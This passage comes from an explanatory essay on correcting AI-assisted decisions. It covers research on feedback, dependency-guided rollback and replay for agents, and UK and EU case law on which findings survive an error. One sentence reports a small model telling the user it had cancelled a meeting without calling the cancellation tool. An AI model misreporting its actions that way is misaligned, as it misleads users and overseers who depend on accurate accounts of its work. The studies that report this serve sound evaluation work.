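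The physicians' reference ratings confirmed only 84 of the audit's 150 supposed errors, so the systems often received corrections to decisions that may have been acceptable. But the results were similar on the 84 confirmed errors, where structured correction resolved 54 percentage points more than bare rejection and led to new harm 11 percentage points more often.

The other weakness is that clinicians disagree about harm. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions, and their agreement on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm was only 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The main audit reduced this problem by using three ratings per decision and senior review. The annotators didn't know which feedback a system had received, so their disagreements should not favour one kind of feedback over another.

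An organisation might prefer to use a language model to check whether its feedback worked. On the hospital cases, by the judge model's estimates, structured corrections resolved 86.2% of errors and led to new potential harm in 45.1% of runs, compared with physician-based estimates of 74.0% and 28.0%. The judge model's estimates were too high for both benefit and harm, so they would need calibration against human ratings.

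### When a model repeats the rejected answer

Feedback can even make the same mistake more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models had to write calls, or short instructions to software tools, for tasks such as finding a contact or saving a file. Harnesses usually leave a failed call and its error message in the context so that the model will try something else.

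To find out whether it does, Gumaan compared the probability of the failed call before and after it entered the context:

*corrective gain = log P(call, given the context before the failure) − log P(call, given the context with the failed call and its error message)*

A positive gain means that the feedback made the model less likely to repeat the failed call. The gain was negative for all six models and averaged about −1.03 per token, so the record of the failure multiplied the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8 (*e* to the power of 1.03). When the model had four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

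The models might have repeated the failed call because they misinterpreted the error message, or because they copied what was already in their context. To separate these explanations, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. The models still became much more likely to repeat the call, and its presence in the context alone accounted for 83% of the total effect. Language models tend to reproduce strings that already appear in their context, and in these small models that tendency had a stronger effect than the error message.

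This explains why better wording did little. A longer error message with a hint about the right argument did not measurably change the probability of repetition, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Quoting the failed call again inside the error message made repetition more likely.

Gumaan then let one model with 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks under different harnesses.

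| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Did the same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

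Deleting the attempt was worst because this model always chose the most probable next token, so given the same context, it wrote the same call again. A model that picks among probable tokens at random might have written a different one.

Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. The model often failed in other ways, such as by reporting that it had cancelled a meeting when it had not called the cancellation tool. The instruction not to repeat raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, although it did not clearly reduce repetition, and Gumaan does not speculate about why.

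These results may not apply to larger models. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger version. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on it. The finding matters most to organisations that run small models on their own computers, often because they cannot send confidential data elsewhere.

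### When the feedback is at fault

A decision-maker can do little with feedback that contradicts itself. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) examines 8,199 runs of a database assistant, mostly with models on a local machine. A server checked each tool call and refused the 14,008 that broke its rules.

Of the 2,100 failed runs, the largest group (36.2%) used the tools but never delivered a result that the server accepted. Runs in which the model never used a tool made up only 17.3%, though the researchers had expected to learn which models were too weak for the job. Part of the problem was the server, which required a certain field in one tool, prohibited the same field in a related tool, and then failed the run because the field was missing.

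The log recorded why each submission was refused but not the submission itself, so defects in the server stayed hidden for ten days. The researchers then captured the submissions, found five defects and repaired the server. Six models gained between 6 and 21 points on a 30-point scale, without any change to the models or their instructions. An agency whose system keeps failing after feedback should therefore check the feedback before replacing the system, which requires having kept both the feedback message and the rejected answer.

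Human reviewers and the models that assist them also make mistakes. In the clinical audit, the annotators considered 72.0% of the corrections clinically valid and the rest at best partly valid.

### Current frontier models

The experiments on games and tool calls used small models, and the main results of the clinical audit pool GPT-5.6 Sol with much weaker systems. These studies therefore don't establish whether the best current models make full use of correct feedback.

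*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 1,000 tasks that involve seeing, planning and controlling robots. In the planning and robot tasks, the model sees the result of each action before it acts again, so it gets feedback from the environment throughout. Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks and Gemini 4 Argon 70.1%, but no model completed half of the robot tasks. Many of these failures had nothing to do with feedback, so the scores don't measure how well the models use it.

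Two of the findings are more directly relevant. Models sometimes repaired a program so that it ran again but still failed to complete the task, much as the clinical systems fixed an error without reaching a safe recovery. Models that reviewed their own work also sometimes reversed correct judgments. Self-review brings in no outside information, so this is little evidence of how a reviewer who has the claimant's payslips would perform. But asking even a frontier model to "reconsider" seems to carry some risk when its first answer was right.

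### Whether detailed feedback is a decision by the reviewer

The feedback that worked best in these experiments contained valid answers. If the decision-maker merely copied one, the reviewer would in effect be substituting their own decision. This would matter in law, because a reviewer may have the power to criticise an agency's decision but not to replace it. It would also blur accountability, since the agency's name would remain on a decision somebody else made.

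The objection is correct for some feedback. When the feedback is "Enter 0 for those 13 fortnights", the income checker has nothing left to decide, and the remaining steps are arithmetic. The structured corrections in the clinical audit also specified the action the system should have taken.

But feedback can narrow the options and still leave the choice to the decision-maker. In the games, the validator listed up to 12 commands in the game's own order, without indicating which of them led to the goal, and the models won far more often than before. Similarly, a reviewer of the income case could tell the agency, "You may impose this penalty only if you find that she misreported her income." The agency would then know which finding was missing, but would still have to decide for itself whether she had misreported.

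Even when feedback dictates one finding, the decision-maker may still have much to decide. In the clinical audit, barely more than half of the resolved errors led to a safe recovery, because the systems still had to make the decisions that followed.

How much the reviewer should decide depends on how many lawful answers remain after the feedback. If there is only one, as with the claimant's income in a given fortnight, the reviewer may as well supply it, provided the record shows that the finding came from the reviewer. If the law leaves the agency a choice, the reviewer can state the fault, the rule and the permissible options, and let the agency choose. The evidence that this approach works comes mainly from games, where the options are easy to list. A reviewer who wants to settle a matter of judgment and has the legal power to do so should openly substitute their own decision, so that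 the claimant knows who is responsible for it.

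## Deciding again only the faulty step and what depends on it

A reviewer who sends feedback leaves the decision-maker to work out what else the error affected. In the clinical audit, the systems often fixed the error and then made an error somewhere else. In a partial re-decision, the reviewer works this out beforehand by tracing which later steps relied on the faulty result.

### Which steps to redo

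To do this, the reviewer needs a dependency graph, which is a record of which steps used the results of which earlier steps. The graph has a node for each input and each step, and an arrow from one node to another if the second used the first. The descendants of a step are all the nodes that a reader can reach from it by following the arrows. If step *v* is wrong, the results in doubt are:

*D(v) = {v} ∪ {all descendants of v}*

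Everything outside *D(v)* stands, because none of it relied on the faulty result. Within *D(v)*, the reviewer corrects *v* and then goes through the descendants in their original order, so that nobody redoes a step before the steps it relies on. A descendant's result stands if it still follows from results that stand. Otherwise, the decision-maker redoes the step with the corrected results.

Suppose the agency in the averaged-income case had used two sources to find that the claimant lives alone: her tax record and an official's visit to her home. If the tax record turned out to belong to somebody else, the finding would be in doubt, but it could stand because the visit would be enough to establish it.

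If redoing a step gives the same result as before, the steps that depend only on that result do not need to be redone. For example, correcting a claimant's income from 400 to 300 leaves her entitlement at 700 because both figures are below the 600 limit, so nothing after that changes.

In the averaged-income case itself, the error is in step 3:

| Step | What it used | Original result | After the partial re-decision |
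|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Claim form | The right person | Stands |
| 2. Household | Step 1, claim form | Lives alone, rate of 700 | Stands |
| 3. Income per fortnight | Step 1, tax record | 1,000 | 0, from her payslips |
| 4. Entitlement and debt | Steps 2 and 3, past payments | 500, debt of 2,600 | 700, no debt |
| 5. Penalty | Step 4 | 260 | None |
| 6. Notice | Steps 1, 4 and 5 | Demand for 2,860 | Demand withdrawn |

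Identity and household do not depend on step 3, so the agency keeps them. Steps 4 to 6 depend entirely on its false income figure, so the agency decides them again. The new entitlement matches what the agency paid her. Somebody has to supply the correct income figure of 0, because if the agency just ran step 3 again, the program would divide 26,000 by 26 and get 1,000.

### A missing arrow

If the graph lacks an arrow, the agency may keep a wrong finding. Suppose instead that the tax record belongs to another woman with the same name, who has a partner. The program takes the claimant's income from this record and also uses it to classify her as living with a partner, so it applies a couple's rate of 500 instead of 700. But the log lists only the claim form as the source for household, because a programmer added the partner check later and forgot to update the log.

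The program calculates an entitlement of 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 600) = 300 a fortnight, a debt of 13 × 400 = 5,200 and a penalty of 520, so it demands 5,720. A reviewer discovers that the record isn't hers. The graph has an arrow from the record to income but none from the record to household, so the agency redoes income, debt, penalty and notice but keeps the rate of 500. With no income, her entitlement is 500 a fortnight, which leaves a debt of 2,600, a penalty of 260 and a demand for 2,860.

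She still owes nothing. But the demand has halved and the file shows that somebody has reviewed it, so the next official may be less inclined to question the rest.

With an ordinary program, an agency can look for unrecorded dependencies by changing one input, running the whole process again and noting which results change. If changing a tax record changes the household finding, the finding depends on that record, even if the log doesn't show it. Recording a dependency that doesn't exist is less dangerous because it only makes the agency redo sound steps, though each repeated step could introduce a mistake.

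### Truth maintenance

The idea is much older than language models. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that stored the justifications for each of its beliefs. A belief was "in" if at least one of its justifications held, and "out" if none did. When the program withdrew an assumption, it checked the beliefs that depended on it and marked as "out" only those with no valid justification left. Doyle also ruled out circular support, so two beliefs could not keep each other "in" after the evidence for both was gone.

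Doyle's program could do this because each inference came with an explicit list of premises. The income checker could produce such a list too, because a programmer can see which variables each line reads. A language model's answer comes with no such list, so recent research has tried either logging what the model cites or assuming that it used everything it had read.

### Dependency-guided rollback repair

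Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, rely on logged citations. They study agents that store memories, which are notes the agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. In one of their cases, a customer support agent had correctly noted that an order had a refund window of 30 days. A faulty update changed this to 45 days, and the agent gave the customer the wrong figure. Their software repairs such a case in five stages:

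1. It builds a dependency graph from the agent's log, which records the memories, claims and tool results that each step cited. The fact that one step came after another does not count as a dependency at this stage.
2. It goes back from the faulty memory to the step that wrote it, then follows the arrows forward. In the refund case, this put 21 nodes in doubt.
3. It checks for independent support. A step stands if it cites at least one source outside the doubtful set, not counting the user's own request. Four later memories in the refund case survived this check.
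4. It makes a plan by fixed rules. It deletes the faulty memory, marks unsupported results as invalid, and selects for replay only the steps that could affect the final answer, along with the step that wrote the faulty memory.
5. It replays those steps in their original order. The model sees the results that stand, but not the invalid ones. It then writes a new final answer, which in this case gave the correct 30 days.

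Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o, a model that was already old by 2026. They planted the faulty memories and identified them for every method, so the results show how well repair works after a correct diagnosis. Diagnosis is often the harder part, according to the research on locating errors. They mainly compared the method with a language model that read the failed run and chose which steps to redo.

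| Method | Correct answer after repair | Repaired cases in which the error returned | Steps replayed | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided repair, replaying every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 75.5% | 24.0 |

To check whether errors returned, the researchers loaded the repaired memories into a fresh agent and asked the same question again. Multiplying the share of cases repaired by the share of repaired cases in which the error did not return gives a rough lasting-repair rate of 63% for the dependency-guided method, 68% for the language model's choices, and 78% for the broad replay. The dependency-guided method, which used the fewest resources, was therefore good at correcting the current customer's answer but less good at ensuring that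 the next customer got a correct one.

Most of the problem came from stale memories, which are outdated facts that a failed update had left in place. The method corrected the answer in 32 of the 34 stale-memory cases, but the error returned in 25 of those 32. With two other models, the comparison reversed, and errors returned less often with the method than when the model chose what to redo. The rates were 9.1% against 10.8% of repaired cases with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 6.1% against 19.6% with Qwen3.6-27B. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

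The support check is deliberately lenient. Wang and colleagues describe a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget. The plan passes if it cites one unaffected source, even if that source supports only the destination. Of the 143 derived memories checked, 141 passed. When the researchers removed the check, correct answers rose slightly, to 88.0%, but the system lost 1.4% of the sound memories and used somewhat more computation.

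That leniency would be a mistake in a benefit decision. Suppose a penalty requires both a debt and a false statement by the claimant, and the agency has evidence of a false statement. If the agency then finds there was no debt, the penalty would still pass the check because it has one sound source, and the claimant would have to pay a penalty on a debt that doesn't exist. An agency should instead ask whether the remaining evidence is enough to support the same finding.

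### When a step may have used everything

A log of citations can also be incomplete in a way that no programmer can fix, because a language model may be influenced by text it doesn't cite. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that everything the model has read influenced it, whether cited or not. The paper is about making an agent behave as if it had never seen an item, such as an address that a user has withdrawn consent to use or a web page containing malicious instructions.

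They treat the agent's state as everything it carries from one step to the next, including the conversation, its summaries and its plans. Each new state depends on the previous state and on whatever the agent observes next:

*state(t) = F(state(t − 1), observation(t))*

Suppose the unwanted item enters at step τ of a run with T steps. The item doesn't affect the states before τ, so the software can keep them. From τ onwards, each step reads the whole state, so nobody can certify that a particular result is free of the item's influence. The software therefore restores the state from just before τ, removes the item and replays the remaining *T − τ + 1* steps, which is six steps if the item entered at step 15 of 20. The same argument should hold when a reviewer replaces a wrong item with a correct one, since the states before τ are unaffected.

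Yao and colleagues prove that the final state will be exactly what it would have been without the item, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The model produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, or the software fixes the source of randomness.
- Everything the agent observes after τ, apart from the item, would have been the same without it.
- The agent has not done anything in the outside world that the software can't reverse.

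The second assumption often fails when people are involved. If the benefit claimant receives the notice and phones to ask for a repayment plan, the agency records her call. She would not have phoned without the false debt, so her call doesn't belong in the corrected history. If the software replayed it anyway, the model might treat her request as an admission that she owed the money.

The researchers compared this method, which they call provenance-guided selective replay, with simpler ways of forgetting. Deleting the stored record made no difference, because the information remained in the agent's answers, summaries and plans. Telling the agent to forget worked on some questions, but when the researchers asked each agent six different questions, at least one answer always revealed the information.

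One of their tests matters especially for decisions about people because it measured influence that agents don't put into words. An agent had to choose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn an earlier preference against one of them. Agents that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. Agents avoided it 100% of the time after deletion or an instruction to forget, and 80% of the time after the researchers removed the original statement but kept the agent's own summaries. After replay, agents avoided it 32% of the time, the same rate as those that had never seen the preference. No agent mentioned the preference. Similarly, a model told to disregard the averaged income might never mention it again and still treat the claimant as someone who had been earning.

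Replay needed 133 tokens of computation, about a ninth of the 1,235 needed for a full restart. However, much of this saving is available without the new method, because a full restart needed only 202 tokens when it reused the stored computation from before τ, as many commercial systems already do. The remaining saving relied on knowing which later turns were unrelated to the item, and the researchers supplied this information.

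An agency can reduce the problem when it designs the system. If one language-model call reads the whole file and makes all the findings, an error in the tax record puts every finding in doubt. If a separate call makes the household finding and never receives the tax record, that finding can't depend on the record. The arrows in the graph then show what each call could have read, so nobody has to trust the model's citations.

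### Choosing a restart point

Replay from a saved state raises the question of which saved state to use. Going back too far wastes sound work, and not going back far enough keeps the cause of the error. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, let a language model choose in two rounds. Their software saves a checkpoint (a copy of the environment and of the agent's context) before each action. When a reviewing model decides that a run has gone wrong, it writes a diagnosis. A selecting model then picks out a stretch of the run that probably contains the cause, and compares short summaries of the checkpoints within it. It looks for:

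*restart point = the latest checkpoint in the stretch at which the cause of the failure is absent*

In the income case, the figure of 1,000 caused the error. It entered during step 3, so the agency restarts from the checkpoint just before that step. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint would also remove the figure, but the agency would have to redo the household finding unnecessarily.

Unlike a system built for forgetting, this one keeps the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It is meant to exclude claims about the current situation that the rollback has made false. After a rollback in the income case, the model could keep the lesson "an annual figure does not prove fortnightly income", but it should drop "the claimant has a debt".

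The full method succeeded on 79.7% of 271 simulated science tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. Keeping the lessons without rolling back gave 75.6%, returning to the beginning each time gave 71.6%, and choosing the checkpoint in a single round gave 72.0%. With this model, a poorly chosen restart point was worse than not going back. With the weaker Qwen3-14B, the choice made little difference, and all versions scored between 34% and 37%. The restart point also mattered in Tyen and colleagues' PaLM 2 experiment, where restarting at the true error repaired more answers than restarting at a random step.

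*REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses tasks that a program can check, so the model does not have to choose the checkpoint. The model plans the moves for a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi. A checking program plays the moves until it reaches an illegal one, and saves the position just before it. The model then gets one chance to continue from there. In a controlled test of recovery, Mazaheri inserted a wrong move into each of 550 correct plans, about a third of the way through, and gave two models different information.

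| What the model received | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The position after the wrong move | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| The same position and a one-line error message | 20.7% | 3.1% |
| A trusted checkpoint, from which to continue | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| The same checkpoint information, but with a restart from the beginning | 82.4% | 94.5% |

Gemini recovered from 80.7% of the errors when it restarted from a checkpoint and from 20.7% when it had only an error message. Both models did even better when they had the checkpoint information but planned again from the start, GPT-5.4-mini by a wide margin. The benefit therefore came from knowing what had gone wrong and where, not from keeping the earlier moves. Mazaheri suggests that the saved position was sometimes a bad place to continue from.

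Checkpoint information wasn't always enough. A method that rolled back and then proposed one move at a time recovered only 13.1% and 4.5%. On a separate set of 775 puzzles, continuing from the checkpoint did better than starting over with Gemini (87.7% versus 84.1%), but worse with GPT-5.4-mini when its reasoning mode was off (61.4% versus 68.0%). Continuing tended to work best when the first plan had gone a long way before it failed.

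The checking program establishes only that each move is legal, not that it is a good one. Similarly, every step in the income case is valid arithmetic, so a program that checked only the calculations would approve all six. Someone therefore needs to compare the household finding with the evidence before the agency treats the state after step 2 as trusted.

### Correcting data that the decision-maker has already read

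Some organisations correct an error by fixing the database and letting the process continue. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Tool State to Scientific Action* with an agent that used GPT-6.1 Sol to plan laboratory work. A separate model had scored 2,009 chemical compounds for the risk that they block a potassium channel in the heart, which can make a drug dangerous. In one task the agent selected the 402 compounds with the highest scores for measurement, and in another it decided whether to test each compound or let it advance untested. Faulty graphics processors had corrupted some of the scores. The agent followed its instructions correctly but used wrong numbers, much as the income checker does when it applies the 50-cent rule.

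The researchers ran 102 requests, and in 39 of them the faulty scores changed the agent's decision. Replacing the file of scores after the agent had read it corrected none of the 39. Restoring the agent to its state before it read the file, and then supplying the right scores, corrected all 39 and left the other 63 decisions unchanged. A corrected decision here is one that matches the decision based on scores from healthy hardware, and it may still be wrong about whether the compound is dangerous.

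The old scores were still in the agent's history and in files it had derived from them, so a new source file had no effect. An agency that corrects a claimant's income in its database should expect the same problem if a model or an official has already written "income: 1,000" in the case notes.

Catching the error early uses fewer tokens. The agent had already used 44,000 tokens on the faulty scores, and restoring it and continuing took about 29,000 more. When the researchers corrected the scores before the agent read them, it needed only one analysis of about 44,000 tokens.

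Yi and colleagues also tested how many scores they needed to recompute. Arithmetic checks flagged suspicious scores, and recomputing only those fixed all but one of the changed decisions, the one for the compound closest to the threshold for testing. They then added a rule to recompute any score within about 0.009 of a boundary, which covered 68 of the 2,009 compounds. After that, the decisions in both tasks were right for all 16 sets of faulty scores. Recomputing the scores of 68 randomly chosen compounds did not fix the remaining error.

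This is useful for any decision with a threshold, because a small error matters only when the score is near the threshold. But the researchers derived the margin of 0.009 from the errors they had seen in an earlier series, so it isn't guaranteed to cover larger ones. For decisions that need a guarantee, they propose acting only when every score within the proven error bounds would lead to the same decision, and otherwise recomputing all the scores.

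### Where partial re-decision fails

Replay can't undo what has happened outside the system. Yu and colleagues note that restoring a checkpoint does not retract an email the agent has sent. If the benefit claimant has paid 500 towards the false debt, the agency must refund her, and if it has reported the debt to anybody else, it must tell them the report was wrong. The original decision contained no such steps, so replay won't produce them. A careless replay can also repeat an outside action, such as by sending a second letter. Yao and colleagues prevent this by simulating consequential actions during the replay instead of carrying them out.

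The evidence may also have changed since the decision. One of Wang and colleagues' shopping agents had to find the cheapest shop for a product, and a faulty memory gave one shop's price as $88.67. Deleting the memory wasn't enough. The software had to run the price comparison again, and this returned $63.99, the lowest price of all. Fresh evidence was right in that case because the user wanted current prices. The benefit claimant's case is about 13 fortnights in the past, so if a partner has moved in since, the old household finding should still stand for that period, but the agency can't use it for her next payment. (EU law has its own rule for resuming a procedure at the point where it became unlawful, which the next section covers.)

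Some steps give a different result when repeated, even if nothing was wrong. Yi and colleagues had a small language model judge scientific claims twice from identical data. It cited different sentences in 8 of 382 pairs of runs and reached a different verdict in 2, although they had set it to avoid random choices. If an agency redoes a step that depended on the error and the result changes, the correction may not be the reason. The agency can roughly estimate how much of the change is due to chance by running the original step several times. It also has a good reason not to redo steps the error didn't affect, because a sound finding could change by chance.

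This problem is harder when people make the decisions. The software in these experiments could restore a model to its state before it read the wrong figure, but an official will remember the 1,000 even if the file no longer contains it.

Finally, some decisions don't divide into steps. In a ranking, each case's position depends on all the others. In the laboratory experiment, two compounds entered the list of 402 because others had dropped out, although their scores had not changed. Similarly, if a housing authority ranks applicants by points and corrects one applicant's total, another may lose her place although her file contains no error. The dependency graph for her decision therefore has to include everyone else's points.

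An overall judgment is even harder to correct. Suppose an official reads the whole file and concludes, partly because of the false debt, that the claimant is dishonest. The official then also doubts her statement that she lives alone, which strengthens the impression of dishonesty. Because the impression and the doubt now depend on each other, there is no order in which to redo the steps, and nobody can say which findings the official would have made without the debt. Correcting the error therefore means deciding again at least the whole judgment and every finding it influenced.

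## How courts decide which parts of a decision stand

A judge who finds an error in an official's decision has to work out how far it spread, often from little more than the file and the written reasons. If the error affected only one finding, the rest can stand, but if it shaped the official's whole view of the case, as when a false debt makes a claimant look dishonest, the whole case has to be decided again. Courts developed the tests for telling these situations apart in cases about human decisions on customs duties, deportation, road building and nuclear fees, and none of the judgments below applies them to a program. But people challenge automated decisions in the same courts, so a claimant who sued over the income checker would face similar tests.

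### Resuming at the point of the error

EU law has a test that closely resembles a partial re-decision. An example is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Eurobolt and Others v Commission and Stafa Group* (2024). In 2009 the EU imposed an anti-dumping duty, an extra charge on goods that foreign producers sell too cheaply, on steel fasteners such as screws and bolts from China. The European Commission then received evidence that traders were sending Chinese fasteners through Malaysia to avoid the duty. After an investigation, the EU extended the duty to fasteners from Malaysia in 2011, and Dutch customs billed Eurobolt and other importers.

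The Commission had to give a committee of member states Eurobolt's comments on its findings at least 10 working days before the committee met, but it missed the deadline. For that reason alone, the Court declared the 2011 regulation invalid in 2019. The Commission reopened the investigation, gave a committee the comments on time, and reached the same conclusion. In April 2020 it reimposed the duty for the original period. Importers who had paid got nothing back, and customs had to recover any refunds already made.

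The Court rejected the importers' argument that the Commission could not cure the missed deadline because it had tainted the whole investigation. An institution may resume a procedure "at the very point" where the irregularity occurred, unless the irregularity made the entire proceeding unlawful. To decide which steps the missed deadline had affected, the Court looked at the deadline's purpose, which was to give member states enough time to study the comments before they took a position. Missing it could taint the committee's deliberation and everything after that, but not the earlier investigation.

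This is much like restoring a checkpoint from just before the error, but the Court relied on the order of the stages rather than on a dependency graph. Because new rules had replaced the old committee procedure, the Commission followed those rather than trying to recreate the conditions of 2011.

The importers also argued that if the Commission could always correct its errors retroactively, the Court's judgments would have no legal effect. They said companies would then have no incentive to sue, and nobody would check the Commission's power. The Court replied that the premise was false, because no EU court had found the 2011 regulation wrong in substance. The 2019 judgment concerned only the procedure, and the Commission had complied by letting the committee deliberate properly.

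That answers the claim that the Commission ignored the judgment, but not the worry about incentives. Eurobolt won its case and then faced the same duty again, and an institution that can always redo a step has less reason to get it right the first time. But cancelling the duty because of a late delivery would have rewarded importers whether or not they owed it. Eurobolt was entitled to a committee that had time to consider its comments, and that committee could have taken a different view. Some nine years after the original decision, it is hard to know how likely that was.

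Repeating a step is more useful when the person's comments would supply evidence the agency lacked. Suppose the agency in the averaged-income case broke the law by not showing the claimant the figure of 1,000 before it calculated the debt. Under the EU test, it could keep its findings on identity and household and resume by inviting her comments on the figure. She would send her payslips, and the agency would then find that she owed nothing.

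### Remaking and remitting

In the UK, the First-tier Tribunal hears evidence in areas such as immigration and benefits, and the Upper Tribunal hears appeals on points of law. If the first tribunal made a legal error, section 12 of the *Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007* lets the Upper Tribunal leave the decision alone or set it aside. If it sets the decision aside, it must either remit the case (send it back) with directions or remake the decision, which is a form of substitution. It can require different judges to hear a remitted case, and it can find facts itself when remaking a decision.

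A Scottish provision, *Disposal of an appeal*, gives similar powers and also lets the Upper Tribunal include its opinion on issues of law or fact in its directions when it sends a case back.

Section 12 does not explain how to choose between remaking a decision and remitting it. For immigration cases, the practice statement in force in 2022 made remaking the normal approach, even if the Upper Tribunal had to find some further facts. The exceptions were cases where the error had deprived someone of a fair hearing, or where the nature or extent of the remaining fact-finding made remittal appropriate.

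*AEB v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Court of Appeal, 2022) concerned a Nigerian man who faced deportation after a four-year sentence for fraud. He had asked the First-tier Tribunal to postpone his hearing so that an independent social worker could report on how his removal would affect his three children. The tribunal refused. The Upper Tribunal held that the refusal made the hearing unfair and set the decision aside without preserving any findings. But it then kept the case because it considered the issues narrow, and dismissed his appeal itself.

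The Court of Appeal held that a case should normally be sent back after an unfair hearing, and that a tribunal must give cogent reasons for doing anything else. It was not enough that the issues were narrow, because narrow issues can still require a lot of fact-finding, and in this case all the facts still had to be found.

The choice of tribunal affected AEB's appeal rights, although the government argued that it made no real difference. A person who loses in the First-tier Tribunal can appeal on any arguable point of law. After the Upper Tribunal has remade a decision, a further appeal must also raise an important point of principle or practice, or there must be some other compelling reason to hear it. By keeping the case, the Upper Tribunal had deprived AEB of both a fair first hearing and an ordinary appeal from it.

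### Reopening one finding

The Upper Tribunal decided *Sufia Begum v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023) less than three months later. Sufia Begum, a Bangladeshi woman of about 70, had come to the UK as a visitor and wanted to stay with her sons. The first judge found that she could look after herself and that her family would support her in Bangladesh. The judge had apparently failed to consider letters from three of her children there explaining why they could not support her. The government conceded the error, and both sides suggested remitting the case.

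The Upper Tribunal refused because the letters affected only the question of support in Bangladesh, which was one part of the assessment. The judge had decided the other parts after a fair hearing, and nobody criticised his findings on her health or on her life in the UK. The tribunal contrasted this with *MM (Sudan)*, a 2014 asylum case that depended entirely on whether the appellant was telling the truth. The judge in that case mistakenly believed that her solicitors had never written to correct her interview record and held this against her, so none of the findings could stand.

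Five weeks after the ruling in *Begum*, another judge of the Upper Tribunal (2023) heard the reopened part of the case.

| Question | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Chronic conditions, but no significant impairment | Stands |
| Self-care | Able to live independently | Stands |
| Family in the UK | Loving relationship with her sons, who support her financially | Stands |
| Support in Bangladesh | Money and practical help available from her family | Her children in the UK would pay, and a son in her village would visit and arrange help at home |
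| Is removal proportionate? | Yes | Yes, after weighing everything again |

The second judge also ruled against Sufia Begum, but gave better reasons. The judge considered each letter and worked out who would pay and who would visit, which the first judge had left vague. The final question also had to be reopened, because its answer depended on the finding about support.

The hearing also exposed a weakness in the order, which preserved findings by topic, such as her "medical condition", without listing them. Her lawyer argued that one preserved finding was that she *would* live alone if she returned. The second judge recorded only that she *had* lived alone for a few months before she left, and found that she would not have to do so again. The judge's list also contained findings outside the topics in the order, such as her familiarity with Bangladeshi culture. A reviewer who preserves findings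 should therefore write out each one. With an automated decision, the agency can also lock the corresponding fields so that a rerun cannot change them by accident.

### When nothing stands

A preserved finding can help either side. In *Begum*, the finding that she could live independently counted against her. In an asylum appeal that the Upper Tribunal (2023) decided in July, the appellant wanted to preserve findings because the first judge had accepted parts of the appellant's account. Both sides agreed that the judge had applied the wrong standard of proof (the degree of certainty the law requires).

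The appellant's lawyer had a good argument for preserving the favourable findings. If the judge had demanded too much certainty, the likelier mistake in an asylum case, any fact that passed the stricter test would also pass the correct one. The Upper Tribunal nevertheless sent the case to a different judge with no findings preserved. Whether someone is telling the truth depends on all the evidence together, and fixed findings about parts of the story would have made it harder for the new judge to assess the whole. The appellant therefore lost some favourable findings but would have the whole case decided again.

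The principle behind these cases, according to the Upper Tribunal's *AB (preserved FtT findings; Wisniewski principles)* (2020), is that findings stand unless a legal error has "undermined" or "infected" them, but there is "no hard-edged answer" to what this means in a particular case. At one extreme, an error about the danger a person faces abroad may have nothing to do with findings about their family life in the UK. At the other, an error in assessing someone's overall credibility will usually undermine every conclusion about whether to believe them.

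AB's own case was closer to the second extreme. He was a doctor who had treated prisoners at the headquarters of Saddam Hussein's military intelligence agency. In 2017 a tribunal decided that this made him complicit in torture, because the torture might have stopped if he had not treated the victims. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning as speculation. AB's lawyers wanted to reopen only that point and keep a separate finding about his contact with prisoners. The Upper Tribunal refused, because it had to decide whether the findings together established complicity. It examined the documents afresh in 2020, more than five years after the first tribunal had ruled on the appeal.

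A remitted case does not have to start again from the beginning. *AB* quotes *Sarkar*, a 2014 Court of Appeal judgment, which confirms that the Upper Tribunal can give directions that limit what the first tribunal reconsiders. But an error about one issue can also lead to new judges. The Solicitors Journal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AB* reports that in 2026 the Court of Appeal sent an unrelated deportation case to a fresh panel of the Upper Tribunal. The dispute was about whether a tribunal could simply accept a partner's account of why she was afraid to move abroad.

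### Repairing a decision during the case

In the examples so far, the first decision was set aside before anyone corrected it. A Dutch court can instead use a procedure called the administrative loop (*bestuurlijke lus*) to keep the case open while the authority corrects its decision.

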